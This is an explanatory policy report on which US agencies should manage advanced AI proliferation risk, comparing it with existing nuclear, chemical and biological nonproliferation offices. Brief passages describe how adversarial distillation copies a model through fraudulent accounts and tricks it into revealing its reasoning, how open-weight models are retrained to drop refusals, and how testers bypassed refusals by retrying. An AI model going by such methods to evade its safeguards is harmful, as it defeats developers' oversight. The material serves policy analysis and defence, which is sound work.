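# Which government bodies should handle advanced AI proliferation risk

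## What AI proliferation is and what government would have to do about it

Proliferation is the spread of a dangerous capability to more states, groups or individuals. Diplomats and soldiers have mostly used the word for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and governments have spent decades building treaties, licensing offices and intelligence units to slow their spread. Advanced AI raises a related worry because a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) might help somebody build such a weapon, and a rival state or criminal group might want to obtain the model itself. Government has to deal with this, but it is far from obvious which body should be responsible. The question is most pressing in the United States, where most of the leading developers are.

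Officials divide the older work into nonproliferation and counterproliferation. Nonproliferation is meant to prevent spread, and the Congressional Research Service's *Counterproliferation in U.S. Policy* (2025) lists its instruments as treaties, international organisations, sanctions and export controls (rules on what people may sell or send abroad). Counterproliferation is what a government does when prevention has failed or is failing, from intelligence work and seizing shipments to military force, such as the US strikes on three Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025.

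The line between nonproliferation and counterproliferation is blurry. Christopher Ford (2018), in *Nonproliferation with Attitude*, a speech from his time as a US assistant secretary of state, conceded that counterproliferation had no official definition and treated it as an especially active part of nonproliferation. In his account, ordinary nonproliferation builds barriers, while counterproliferation targets a particular transfer or the network behind it. His classic case is the *BBC China*, a ship carrying uranium centrifuges from the Pakistani smuggler A.Q. Khan to Libya. The United States and its partners diverted it to Italy in October 2003, which kept the centrifuges from reaching Libya. Governments can seldom stop the spread of AI by intercepting a single shipment.

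### Two risks under one name

People use "AI proliferation" for two different things. One is AI-assisted weapons proliferation, in which AI helps someone make or obtain a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon. *Generative AI and WMD Nonproliferation* (Natasha Bajema, 2024), a primer for diplomats, warns that both states and non-state groups could use AI to develop weapons. The important measure is uplift, or how much a tool improves a person's ability to do harm compared with having no such tool. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers measure uplift by comparing people who attempt a task with the model's help to a baseline, such as people who have only the internet, and attributing the difference to the model.

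The other is the spread of AI capability, in which powerful AI itself reaches more actors through release, sale, access, copying or theft, whether or not a traditional weapon is involved. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) called this "the Proliferation Problem". It argued that if a developer released a model openly or had it stolen, any dangerous ability in the model, including one the developer had never noticed, could quickly reach criminals and hostile governments.

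An office that is good at one of these may be poor at the other. For example, a graduate student with some laboratory training might want to grow a dangerous virus and ask a chatbot questions from an ordinary paid account. The model never leaves the company in this case. To deal with the student, a government needs biologists who know which steps amateurs fail at and are cleared to discuss them. Its best remedy may be something unrelated to AI, such as having the firms that sell synthetic DNA screen their orders.

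A foreign software firm might open thousands of accounts under false names to copy the same model's skill at programming. The biologists would have little to contribute to this case, which involves tracing payments and network addresses, finding out who owns the firm, and deciding whether to penalise its trade. People who do that work well would probably miss the student, whose account looks like any other customer's.

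Lessons from weapons control also apply to some AI risks better than others. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* argues that nuclear controls were at least somewhat enforceable because the weapons depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers* (2026) adds that nuclear technology began inside government, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology involving many more private actors. Someone planning a poisoning still has to buy and handle chemicals, so some existing weapons controls should still work against AI-assisted weapons proliferation, but they look much weaker against the copying of a file.

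The two risks overlap. A model that anyone can download and that gives real uplift with a pathogen is a case of both, so simply giving each risk its own office would not work either.

### Four routes, followed by one model

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy and suitable computers can run the model. Suppose a US company has just finished training a model named Heron, which would substantially help a novice with a dangerous virus and can find software flaws faster than most professionals. For now, the weights are on the company's servers and no outsider has used them. The government has the most options at this point. It can test Heron, or make the company test it, and ask for changes before anyone else gets access.

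**Hosted access.** The company sells access to Heron, first through a chat application and then through an API, which lets other firms' software send requests to the model. Customers get Heron's answers but not its weights. Andrew Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, observes that in such cases access to a capability crosses a border while the technology stays at home. A government can require the company to check who its customers are and to report suspicious use. It can also bar certain users or countries, or restrict the model as a whole, as the US government did in June 2026 with two of Anthropic's models.

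Mistakes are easiest to correct with hosted access, because the company can watch for misuse, close accounts, repair safeguards and withdraw the model. But this oversight depends on the company, and Reddie worries that firms become the gatekeepers of a strategic technology while their commercial interests conflict with that role. Reddie also considers it unattainable to build safeguards that nobody can ever bypass. The student with the virus is a problem on this route even if everything else about Heron is secure.

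**Open release.** Suppose instead that the company publishes Heron's weights for anyone to download, making it an open-weight model. If the company regrets this a week later, the websites hosting the file can take it down, which Bengio and colleagues think deters many casual users. But anyone who already has a copy keeps it and can choose whether to install any fixes. The company can't monitor how people use these copies or stop them by banning their accounts. Heron was trained to refuse harmful requests, but someone with a copy can retrain it to comply.

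Sometimes even that effort is unnecessary. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro through a set of hacking tasks, and when the model occasionally refused one, the testers got past the refusal by trying a few more times, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

So a government has to act before an open release to use nearly all of its options. It could have testers try to strip out Heron's safeguards and see what the model will then do. It could insist on a staged release to gradually larger groups, or on official approval of the model's licence, an option in *Policy Approaches* from NTIA, the US telecommunications agency. It could press the company to filter dangerous material out of the training data. Bengio and colleagues report that filtering can be ten times as effective against malicious retraining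 as defences added later, though it may reduce some useful abilities. None of these measures gives certainty. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that it is still unclear how to rigorously estimate the worst that a model will do after realistic tampering.

Once a model's weights are published, government can only prepare, and it has little time to do so. AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, matched closed models released four months earlier on narrow hacking tasks, and got as far in a simulated attack on a company network as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The simulated attacks are weaker evidence because AISI has few of them, and the results cover only hacking. AISI regards the gap as time for defenders to get ready. Helen Toner's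 *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* proposes building policy around such "adaptation buffers" instead of trying to stop the spread. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro both come from Chinese companies, so a US rule about publishing weights would not have applied to either.

**Theft.** Even if the company keeps Heron closed, an intruder could copy the weights. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, public case of weight theft as of December 2025, but they also cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers. A model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop is an obvious target. The thief would have an unmonitored frontier model and no reputation to protect.

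To protect model weights from theft, a government can set security standards and inspect against them. It can also give developers secret intelligence, which they cannot get themselves, about who is trying to break in. Once the weights are stolen, it can investigate and prosecute, but there is no physical shipment to intercept. Some protections, such as securing hardware supply chains, take years to put in place, so whoever has this job needs to start well before a Heron exists.

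**Distillation.** The last route is to train one model on another model's answers in order to copy its abilities. This doesn't require access to the weights, so securing them doesn't prevent it. Developers routinely use distillation for legitimate reasons, usually to make a smaller, cheaper version of their own model. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, explains the hostile version. The copier opens accounts, often under false identities, and sends Heron many prompts chosen to draw out a particular skill. It collects the answers, along with Heron's step-by-step reasoning if it can trick the model into revealing it, and trains its own model to imitate them. It can also have Heron grade its own model's attempts at hard problems, so that the new model learns which strategies succeed.

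Anthropic reports, according to CNAS, that three Chinese companies drew more than 16 million exchanges from its Claude models and that a single network ran over 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. CNAS thinks the copiers gained considerably and wants firm action. But it acknowledges that measuring the gain directly would require training the same model twice, with and without the copied answers, and that no outside analyst has what is needed to do this.

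A government may be most useful against distillation by helping companies detect it. Heron's developer sees the requests sent to its own servers, but requests made through a cloud company go to that company, which may have promised its customers not to share what they type. A copier who spreads the work over several providers therefore shows each of them only a fragment. A government could give the companies legal permission to pool what they notice, and could publish its own warnings. In September 2026, three US agencies issued a joint advisory that named six Chinese companies, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. A government could also punish copiers. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), discusses trade blacklisting and sanctions.

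One route can also lead to another. If the firm that distilled Heron publishes its copy, hosted access in one country has led to open release in another, and a US ban on publishing Heron's own weights has achieved little. Only a test of the copy would show whether it also acquired Heron's knowledge of viruses.

### The jobs that follow

Heron's travels suggest six jobs for a government to hand out.

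| Job | Purpose | Power needed |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models | Learn whether a model gives weapons uplift, ideally before release | Early access to the model; access to weapons secrets; a way to delay release, if the result is to bind |
| Controlling transfers and access | Decide who may receive weights or use a hosted model, and on what terms | Licensing, compulsory customer checks, penalties |
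| Guarding weights | Keep thieves out | Security standards, inspection, permission to share secret intelligence |
| Investigating and responding to misuse | Find and stop people who use, steal or copy models to do harm | Access to company records, search, prosecution, sanctions |
| Dealing with other governments | Reach developers and copies abroad | Authority to negotiate and to share sensitive findings |
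| Coordinating the whole | Notice when closing one route pushes traffic onto another | A claim on other agencies' information and the standing to settle their disputes |

Proposals tend to be weakest in the column on powers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews one framework built around compulsory testing before release. It notes that the tester could not block a release, and that a developer could go ahead if the tester missed its deadline. An understaffed tester would therefore do little to hold up a release.

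The jobs in the table don't require six separate offices. One office could do two of them, or several offices could share one. A shared job needs a lead agency, which is answerable for the result.

### A mandate is not a power

An office's mandate is the job assigned to it by statute, executive order or a department's internal instruction. Statutory authority is a power that Congress has granted in law. An office can have a mandate without the statutory authority to carry it out, which is easy to miss when reading an announcement.

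If a cabinet secretary instructs an office to test frontier models for weapons uplift, the office has a mandate and can ask the company for Heron. If the company declines, the office can compel it only if a law gives the office that power, or if another agency has such a power and is willing to use it. An executive order alone isn't enough, because a president who wants to bind a private company generally has to draw on a power that Congress has already granted. Congress has granted many such powers for older nonproliferation work. Ford mentions the Iran, North Korea, and Syria Nonproliferation Act, under which the United States can penalise any person, company or government that supplies controlled items to those countries.

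Even an office with a statute may find that the statute does not quite fit. Reddie's example is export control. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the executive branch broad powers over dual-use technologies, those with both civilian and weapons uses, which at first glance include AI. But export controls traditionally assume that an item moves from one jurisdiction to another. Lawyers disagree about whether a foreigner who types a question into Heron has received an export, and a company with enough at stake could take the matter to court.

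A mandate without a statute behind it is also easier to lose, because a new secretary can quickly cancel a predecessor's instruction, while only Congress can repeal a statute. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* recommends formally authorising the government's existing centres of AI expertise to protect their missions from political turnover. It also recommends giving them more money and some leverage over other agencies. But statutes are harder to update. A law that defined "frontier model" or "export" in 2026 could be badly out of date two years later, and the office that relied on it would have to ask Congress to amend it.

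## How the United States divides nuclear, chemical and biological nonproliferation

Most of the work against nuclear, chemical and biological weapons rests on statutes that Congress passed decades apart, each written for a different material, and assigned to different departments. As of late 2026, about a dozen federal offices share the work. Some handle one kind of weapon, and others, such as the Commerce Department's export licensing office, handle all three.

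### Nuclear weapons

A US company can't ship a power reactor or its fuel to another country until the two governments have a cooperation agreement, known as a 123 agreement after the section of the Atomic Energy Act that requires it. The other government promises, among other things, to keep what it receives out of weapons and to let international inspectors check. The State Department negotiates the agreement with technical help from the Energy Department, and Congress then has a limited time to vote to block it. In *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department*, DiNanno (2026), the under secretary of state in charge of arms control, told senators in March 2026 that one such agreement had entered into force and his negotiators had finished five more in the little over six months since State merged its arms control and nonproliferation bureaus.

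The company next applies to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), an independent agency that licenses exports of reactors, their main components and their fuel. Most of the NRC's work is domestic. It licenses and inspects civil power plants, research reactors and fuel factories, and sets the security standards their owners must meet.

A US company exporting a reactor will also want to send drawings, train operators and lend engineers, which requires permission from the Energy Department under Part 810 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Part 810 applies to American help with foreign nuclear work even if nothing physical crosses a border, and it can apply when a company shows its designs to a foreign employee in the United States. The department has given standing permission for many kinds of help to a list of trusted countries, and companies using it mainly have to report what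 they did. For other countries, and for the most sensitive technology, the company must apply for a specific authorisation. The secretary of energy can grant one only after finding that the transfer would not harm US interests, getting the State Department's agreement, and consulting the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Commerce and Defense departments. Part 810 is the closest the nuclear system comes to controlling unclassified information rather than equipment and uranium.

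Commerce may be involved in the sale too, if the plant needs ordinary industrial equipment that could also help a weapons programme. So a company may have to deal with four bodies to sell a single reactor. It can at least find out in advance which of them must approve what, although the arrangement sounds wasteful.

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) has most of the responsibility for material that could go straight into a bomb. Future of Life Institute's profile *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA)* describes the agency as a semi-autonomous part of the Energy Department that Congress established in 2000. NNSA maintains the country's own nuclear weapons, guards the uranium and plutonium at its sites, and runs the emergency team that would respond to a stolen or improvised device. It also helps other countries secure or give up weapons-grade material. According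 to Future of Life Institute's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation (DNN)*, NNSA's nonproliferation office strengthens the tools international inspectors use, helps governments tighten their export controls, and develops sensors to detect secret fuel production and nuclear tests.

NNSA therefore knows more than any other civilian agency about how nuclear weapons work, but its power over private companies is more limited. The Future of Life Institute notes that much of NNSA's regulatory authority comes from the Energy Department's broader powers.

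Abroad, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors to countries that have renounced nuclear weapons by treaty. The inspectors compare each country's records of its uranium and plutonium with what they measure on site. The United States, as a recognised nuclear-armed state, lets the IAEA inspect only the civil sites it chooses to offer.

### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons and gives inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) access to private chemical plants. The State Department is the official US contact for the OPCW and handles the diplomacy. The Commerce Department collects American companies' declarations of the chemicals they make and use above certain quantities, and its staff accompany the inspectors on plant visits. The Defense Department does the equivalent for military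 sites. It also had the much larger job of destroying the country's declared chemical weapons, which it finished in July 2023.

This division works reasonably well for its purpose of showing other governments that the United States isn't making chemical weapons. It does little to stop someone from stealing toxic chemicals from a plant. The country had a separate programme for that, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, run by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in the Department of Homeland Security.

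Under the programme, anyone holding more than a set amount of any of about 300 chemicals had to tell CISA. The agency rated about 3,200 sites as high-risk, based on how dangerous they would be if terrorists attacked or robbed them. The owners of these sites had to write security plans, and CISA inspectors checked that they had carried them out. CISA also checked the names of people with access to the chemicals against the government's terrorist watchlist.

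Congress had only ever authorised the programme for limited periods. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but Senator Rand Paul blocked a quick vote in the Senate, and the authority lapsed on 28 July. Congress had still not revived it two years later. CISA kept its experts and could still advise any company that asked, but it could no longer require a security plan, enter a site to inspect it or check employees against the watchlist. Companies also no longer had to report new stocks, so CISA's records of where dangerous chemicals were held began to go out of date. A careful company would have kept its fences and cameras, but CISA had no way of finding out which companies had done so.

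### Biological weapons

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with ties to white supremacist groups, ordered plague bacteria by mail from a commercial supplier. Possessing the bacteria was not a crime, and prosecutors convicted Harris of wire fraud for misrepresenting himself in the order. Congress responded in 1996 by requiring controls on shipments of dangerous pathogens. After the anthrax letters of 2001, Congress extended the controls to possession.

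The result is the select agent list, which covers viruses, bacteria and toxins that a laboratory may hold only if it registers with the government. Two agencies jointly manage it, as the Federal Select Agent Program explains. A division of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) regulates agents that cause disease in people, and a division of the Agriculture Department's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service regulates those that threaten animals and plants. Some, such as anthrax, threaten both people and animals. A notice in the Federal Register (2024) calls these "overlap" agents and makes them subject to both agencies. Registered laboratories must accept inspections and report thefts, losses and releases, and the FBI checks the background of everyone who will have access. The CDC division also issues permits for importing infectious material and, according to CDC (2026),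 evaluates whether recipients have suitable safety measures.

In its annual report for 2024, the Federal Select Agent Program found registered laboratories compliant overall and judged that none of the few incidents they reported had posed a significant risk to public health or agriculture. The program was assessing its own oversight, though nothing obvious contradicts its findings. The larger worry is about people who never register. Someone who wants a virus on the program's list may try to order pieces of its DNA, and the government's policy on how sellers should screen such orders has been unsettled. *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* (2026), an August 2026 Washington Post article carried by the Philadelphia Inquirer, reports that President Trump ordered a replacement for the 2024 policy by August 2025, and that it had not appeared a year after the deadline.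 A White House official told the Post that the old policy was inadequate and technically limited, which may well be true but doesn't explain why the replacement is late.

Biology also lacks the international inspectors that the other two fields have. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans developing or stockpiling the weapons, but it created no body to check compliance. Governments spent years negotiating an inspection system until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. A very small office in Geneva helps members with meetings and paperwork, and members exchange unverified annual declarations. The State Department leads for the United States here as well. DiNanno told senators that his staff were trying to establish an AI verification system for the treaty "in the very near term". Any such system will have to distinguish tanks for growing vaccine ingredients from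 tanks for growing weapons, which look much alike.

The Philadelphia Inquirer also points out that no single federal agency has ever been responsible for biosecurity, which includes laboratory security, public health and diplomacy. Responsibility for the chemical and nuclear fields is also divided among agencies, but each field has clearer boundaries. Someone worried about a theft of plutonium knows to call the Energy Department, while someone worried about an odd order for DNA could reasonably call the CDC, the FBI, the Commerce Department or the White House, and any of them might think another was responsible.

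### Offices that deal with all three

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), in the Commerce Department, licenses exports of dual-use goods, software and technology, while the State Department licenses arms exports. BIS keeps a long list of controlled items, including high-grade vacuum pumps, corrosion-resistant reactor vessels and large fermenters. It can also require a licence for an unlisted item if the exporter knows, or BIS tells the exporter, that the buyer will use it for a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon. This catch-all rule matters because a weapons programme can often use equipment slightly worse than the listed kind.

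Under a 2005 executive order, the Treasury Department can freeze the US assets of anyone who spreads weapons of mass destruction or helps pay for their spread, and Americans may then not do business with them. The State Department can name targets under the same order. Because most international banks need access to dollars, a Treasury listing can hurt a smuggler who has never been to the United States.

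In the Defense Department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA) does much of the physical work abroad. Its best-known programme began when the Soviet Union broke up and the United States sent money and engineers to help the successor states dismantle missiles and secure warheads. DTRA has since helped other countries secure laboratories and destroy chemical stocks. In 2014 a Defense Department crew neutralised about 600 tonnes of Syrian chemicals aboard a ship in the Mediterranean, using equipment that DTRA had helped to develop. The FBI handles crimes involving these weapons within the United States. It created a Weapons of Mass Destruction Directorate in 2006 and placed specialists in its field offices, so that a university that finds a vial missing, for example, has a local agent to call.

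Congress has just rearranged US intelligence work on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The National Counterproliferation and Biosecurity Center began in 2005 within the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the spy agencies. The Congressional Research Service's *National Counterproliferation and Biosecurity Center* (2022) called it the primary US organisation for managing the collection, analysis and distribution of intelligence on these weapons. But in August 2025 ODNI declared the centre redundant because parts of the National Intelligence Council, ODNI's group of senior analysts, already followed the subject. ODNI also said that global health problems were outside its core mission, and expected to save about $29 million a year by cutting the centre back.

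Congress went further in a law of 18 December 2025, which told the director of national intelligence to close the centre within 180 days, by 16 June 2026. In late April, Intelligence Online's *Comment le renseignement américain s'attaque au défi des biotechnologies* (2026) described the centre as in its last weeks. The duties remain, according to the text published by the Senate Intelligence Committee (2025), and the director must appoint an official to oversee them. But they are weaker, because the director has only to "support efforts to" do what the centre was meant to do itself, which was to "prevent and halt" proliferation. Counsel Stack's *National Counterproliferation and Biosecurity Center*, an annotated copy of the statute, shows that Congress also deleted the words that made the head of the centre the intelligence community's "principal coordinator" on the subject.

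ODNI's argument about redundancy seems only half right. In 2024 Congress had already deleted analysis from two of the centre's listed duties, one general and one biological, and reworded several others to stress coordination, as the amendments listed by Counsel Stack show. The National Intelligence Council may well have enough analysts on the subject, but following a threat is a different job from being able to tell several agencies to stop collecting the same thing and start collecting what they have all missed.

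The National Security Council (NSC) sits above all these offices. Its White House staff bring departments together and take disputes to the president. How well this works depends heavily on whether anyone on the staff knows the subject. Former officials told the Post that up to 30 White House people worked on biological security at the end of the Biden administration, and that at times in the second Trump administration nobody did so full time, The Philadelphia Inquirer reports. The NSC closed its health security unit. The people who filled in included a junior fellow without a security clearance and two CIA employees with little background in the field. The same reorganisations broke up the parts of ODNI and Homeland Security that dealt with biological threats.

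Congress had also created a separate White House office for pandemics, which had 15 employees at its peak in 2024. Everyone in it had left by the end of June 2025, Think Global Health found, and the NSC's senior director for biosecurity resigned in July. In 2026, the White House appointed one health official to the office and a biosecurity specialist to the NSC, according to NOTUS. Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* says that having a separate office had split pandemic planning from the rest of biological defence, but that the loss of staff was still damaging.

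### One export licence, day by day

Departments often disagree about exports, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has a detailed procedure for handling these disagreements. President Clinton established it in Executive Order 12981 (Federal Register, *Administration of Export Controls*, 1995). The current version, with a few later amendments, is in section 750.4 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which BIS's *Part 750* reproduces as of March 2026.

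Imagine a firm in Ohio that makes machines for winding carbon fibre into tubes. A foreign customer wants to buy one to make hydrogen tanks. A similar machine could make rotors for the centrifuges that enrich uranium, so the firm needs a licence. If the departments disagree at every stage, the timetable looks like this:

| Latest day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | BIS registers the application |
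| 9 | BIS refers it to State, Energy and Defense |
| 39 | The three departments send their recommendations |
| 53 | The chair of the Operating Committee decides |
| 58 | A department that disagrees appeals |
| 69 | The Advisory Committee on Export Policy votes |
| 74 | The head of a dissenting department appeals |
| 85 | The Export Administration Review Board votes |
| 90 | The head of a dissenting department appeals to the president |

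BIS first checks the firm's paperwork, the customer's reliability and any intelligence on the customer. It can decide some types of application alone if the other departments have told it they don't need to see them, but they want to see this one. Energy looks mainly at the nuclear risk and Defense at the military risk, while State looks at both and several others. A group of nuclear specialists from the departments, chaired by State, may also discuss the case.

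Suppose that State and Defense would approve the sale if the customer accepts visits from US officials, but Energy wants to refuse because hydrogen tanks don't require such a precise machine. Energy must give its reasons and cite the law and regulation that support them. If it doesn't respond within its 30 days, BIS may treat it as having no objection. This rule helps keep applications moving, since an overworked department can't block a sale by failing to respond.

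Because the departments disagree, the case goes to the Operating Committee. Its members discuss it, but the chair, appointed by the secretary of commerce, decides alone. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Operating Committee (OC)* gives 14 days as the average for this step, so some decisions presumably take longer. The chair approves the sale on the condition that the visits take place.

Energy can appeal, but only in a letter from a Senate-confirmed official. The Advisory Committee on Export Policy, made up of assistant secretaries, then decides by majority vote. If Energy loses again, the secretary of energy must personally appeal to the Export Administration Review Board, where the cabinet secretaries vote. The next appeal is to the president. Each step requires someone more senior to spend time and risk their reputation over one winding machine, so departments have good reason to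 appeal only when they care a great deal.

Commerce chairs all three bodies, but it has only one vote on the two upper ones, where the other members can outvote it. This partly answers the fair objection that a department responsible for helping American business will favour exports too much. Commerce is still responsible for the outcome, because BIS issues the licence whoever wins the argument.

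The 90-day clock also stops while the firm answers questions, while US officials abroad check on the customer, and while State seeks promises from the customer's government about how the machine will be used. An application can therefore take far longer than three months without anyone missing a deadline.

If the government decides to refuse a license, BIS must notify the firm within five days and explain why, as far as national security allows. The firm has 20 days to reply, and unless BIS changes its mind, the refusal becomes final 45 days after the notice. The firm has another 45 days to appeal. A former chair of the Operating Committee, writing for the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims, acknowledged that companies hear the decision but not the concerns each agency raised, and that this can be frustrating. Clinton's order also gives companies no right to challenge the process in court.

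The order is still in use three decades later, and a copy of the regulations that CustomsMobile checked in August 2026 refers to it. Under the rules, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency officially retains the right to review licences, even though the State Department absorbed it in 1999.

Export controls also continued after their main statute expired. It had already expired when Clinton signed the order, so he relied on a law giving presidents economic powers in an emergency. His successors did the same for most of the time until Congress passed a permanent statute in 2018. CISA had no such law to rely on when its chemical security authority expired in 2023, and its program lapsed.

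### Why the three divisions differ

The three systems differ partly because of who owns the materials. Governments made nearly all the uranium and plutonium suitable for bombs, and in the United States the government still owns most of it, so NNSA can protect much of the dangerous material by running its own sites well. Companies own toxic industrial chemicals, so the government has to regulate or persuade them, and after July 2023 it relied largely on persuasion. Pathogens are kept in universities, hospitals and private laboratories, and many also occur in nature. Anthrax, for example, can survive in soil for decades. A government therefore can't take custody of all pathogens, though it can license the people who work with them.

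The materials also differ in how easy they are to track. Uranium and plutonium are radioactive, enriching uranium takes a substantial plant, and an inspector who weighs what goes in and out has some chance of noticing that a few kilograms are missing. Chemicals can be traced through tanks, lorries and invoices, but most of this activity is legitimate. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used to make both ballpoint ink and mustard gas. Counting barely helps with pathogens, because a thief can take a trace from a vial, leave the vial where it was and grow more elsewhere. The select agent programme therefore concentrates more on who enters a laboratory and how well it is run than on how much of an agent it holds.

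International inspections also shape the domestic arrangements. Because the OPCW can inspect American chemical plants, the government has to know what the plants make and be ready to receive the inspectors, so the Commerce Department acquired staff and a legal duty to do this. The biological treaty has no inspectors, which is probably one reason no American office ever had to take charge of the whole biological field, although its mixture of public health, agriculture and defence would have made that hard anyway.

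The physical differences between nuclear, chemical and biological materials limit what a reorganisation can achieve, but political and staffing decisions also shape the current division. The Senate let chemical security lapse for reasons unrelated to the chemicals themselves, and the White House could hire more biologists next month. The physical differences matter for AI because model weights are like pathogens in all three respects: private organisations hold most of them, a thief can copy them without removing anything, and no treaty body inspects them.

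As of late 2026 the main jobs fall to these bodies:

| Job | Nuclear | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulating holders at home | NRC for civil sites; Energy for its own | Commerce for treaty declarations; CISA's security powers lapsed in 2023 | CDC and Agriculture for listed agents |
| Securing or destroying material abroad | NNSA and DTRA | DTRA | DTRA |
| Licensing exports | NRC for reactors and fuel; Energy for know-how; Commerce for dual-use items | Commerce for dual-use items; State for weapons agents | Commerce for dual-use items; State for weapons agents |
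| Negotiating with other governments | State, with Energy's help | State | State |
| Inspecting under a treaty | IAEA | OPCW | Nobody |
| Investigating crimes | FBI | FBI | FBI, which also vets laboratory staff |
| Freezing assets | Treasury and State | Treasury and State | Treasury and State |
| Coordinating intelligence | ODNI | ODNI | ODNI |
| Settling disputes between departments | NSC; for dual-use exports, the Commerce-chaired committees | Same | Same, with few specialist staff at the NSC |

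## What past mergers and closures of nonproliferation offices show

Presidents and Congress have rearranged US nonproliferation offices many times, usually to end duplication or to draw attention to a neglected threat. People give the same reasons for reorganising government around AI. The evidence on whether the earlier changes worked is patchy, mostly because hardly anyone defined success in advance.

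### Splitting the Atomic Energy Commission

The Atomic Energy Commission, which Congress created in 1946, made U.S. nuclear weapons. In 1954 Congress also told it to help companies build nuclear power plants and to decide whether those plants were safe. A commissioner who delayed a reactor over a safety concern was therefore also delaying the industry the commission was supposed to help build. In hearings in 1972 and 1973, some of the commission's own experts questioned its rules for emergency cooling, which damaged its credibility as a regulator.

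Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over regulating civil nuclear plants. The weapons and most of the research went to another new agency, the Energy Research and Development Administration, which became part of the Energy Department in 1977.

The split ended the formal conflict of interest, but the NRC kept some of its predecessor's habits. Many of its first employees came from the old commission's regulatory staff. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission concluded that the earlier enthusiasm for promoting nuclear power still influenced how the NRC regulated it.

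The weapons plants are a rough comparison, because the split didn't give them an outside regulator. The officials who had to produce warheads on schedule also kept overseeing most of the safety and waste disposal at their own sites. In 1989 the FBI raided Rocky Flats, a weapons plant near Denver, and the contractor that ran it later pleaded guilty to environmental crimes. Secrecy and Cold War pressure also contributed, so separate regulation might not have prevented the crimes. Still, the case is a reason to be wary of asking one office both to promote American AI and to decide whether a model is too dangerous to sell.

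### Three mergers at the State Department

The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency was created in 1961 as an independent body that could argue for arms control even when this was inconvenient for diplomats and generals. President Clinton agreed to merge it into the State Department, partly to satisfy Senator Jesse Helms, who wanted to abolish several foreign affairs agencies. The merger took effect in April 1999. The department gained an under secretary for arms control and international security, with one bureau for arms control and another for nonproliferation. It added a verification bureau in 2000 because members of Congress worried that nobody was properly checking whether other countries kept their agreements.

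In 2004 State's inspector general found that the three bureaus had unclear lines of authority and uneven workloads and tended to compete with each other, according to *State Department* (2009), a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Five years after the merger, State still hadn't agreed on how to word each bureau's responsibilities in its manual.

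It is hard to tell how much of this came from the structure and how much from the people. The Arms Control Association's *Reorganization Run Amok*, a scathing account of the period, blames the under secretary, John Bolton, for encouraging the other two bureaus to intrude on the nonproliferation bureau, which he distrusted. At a 2004 meeting on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, three assistant secretaries, an under secretary and an ambassador all delivered American statements, two of them embarrassingly similar. A clear manual wouldn't have stopped a determined under secretary, but the nonproliferation bureau could have cited it when the other bureaus intruded.

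The State Department's inspector general recommended merging the arms control and nonproliferation bureaus and shrinking the verification bureau. Secretary Condoleezza Rice announced the merger in July 2005 but gave the verification bureau more work. The merged bureau opened on 13 September, the day after the department finished consulting Congress. Three of its offices had no employees that day, according to the Arms Control Association. A panel of political appointees then ran the merger, and GAO found that none of its members had experience with anything similar. The panel passed over the two bureaus' career civil servants when choosing acting heads for five of the twelve offices, and many experienced staff left.

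GAO compared the staffing of all the affected bureaus before the change and in 2008:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Offices and functions | 30 | 26 |
| Senior executives | 27 | 20 |
| All higher-ranking employees | 91 | 100 |
| Administrative support staff | 44 | 50 |

The State Department wanted a less top-heavy organisation. It removed some of the most senior jobs and added more just below them. Employees still complained that some offices had too much work and others too little, and that the bureaus overlapped.

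GAO concluded that State couldn't show the merger had succeeded, but not that it had failed. State had never defined the merger's goals or chosen a way to measure them. It had fully followed only one of the eight practices that GAO associates with successful mergers, and partly followed two. State accepted GAO's recommendations. There is quite strong evidence that State handled the merger badly, because an auditor and an angry critic agree on much of it, but much weaker evidence that nonproliferation itself suffered. Even the Arms Control Association article said it was too early to name a specific harm, and predicted that the damage would build up slowly.

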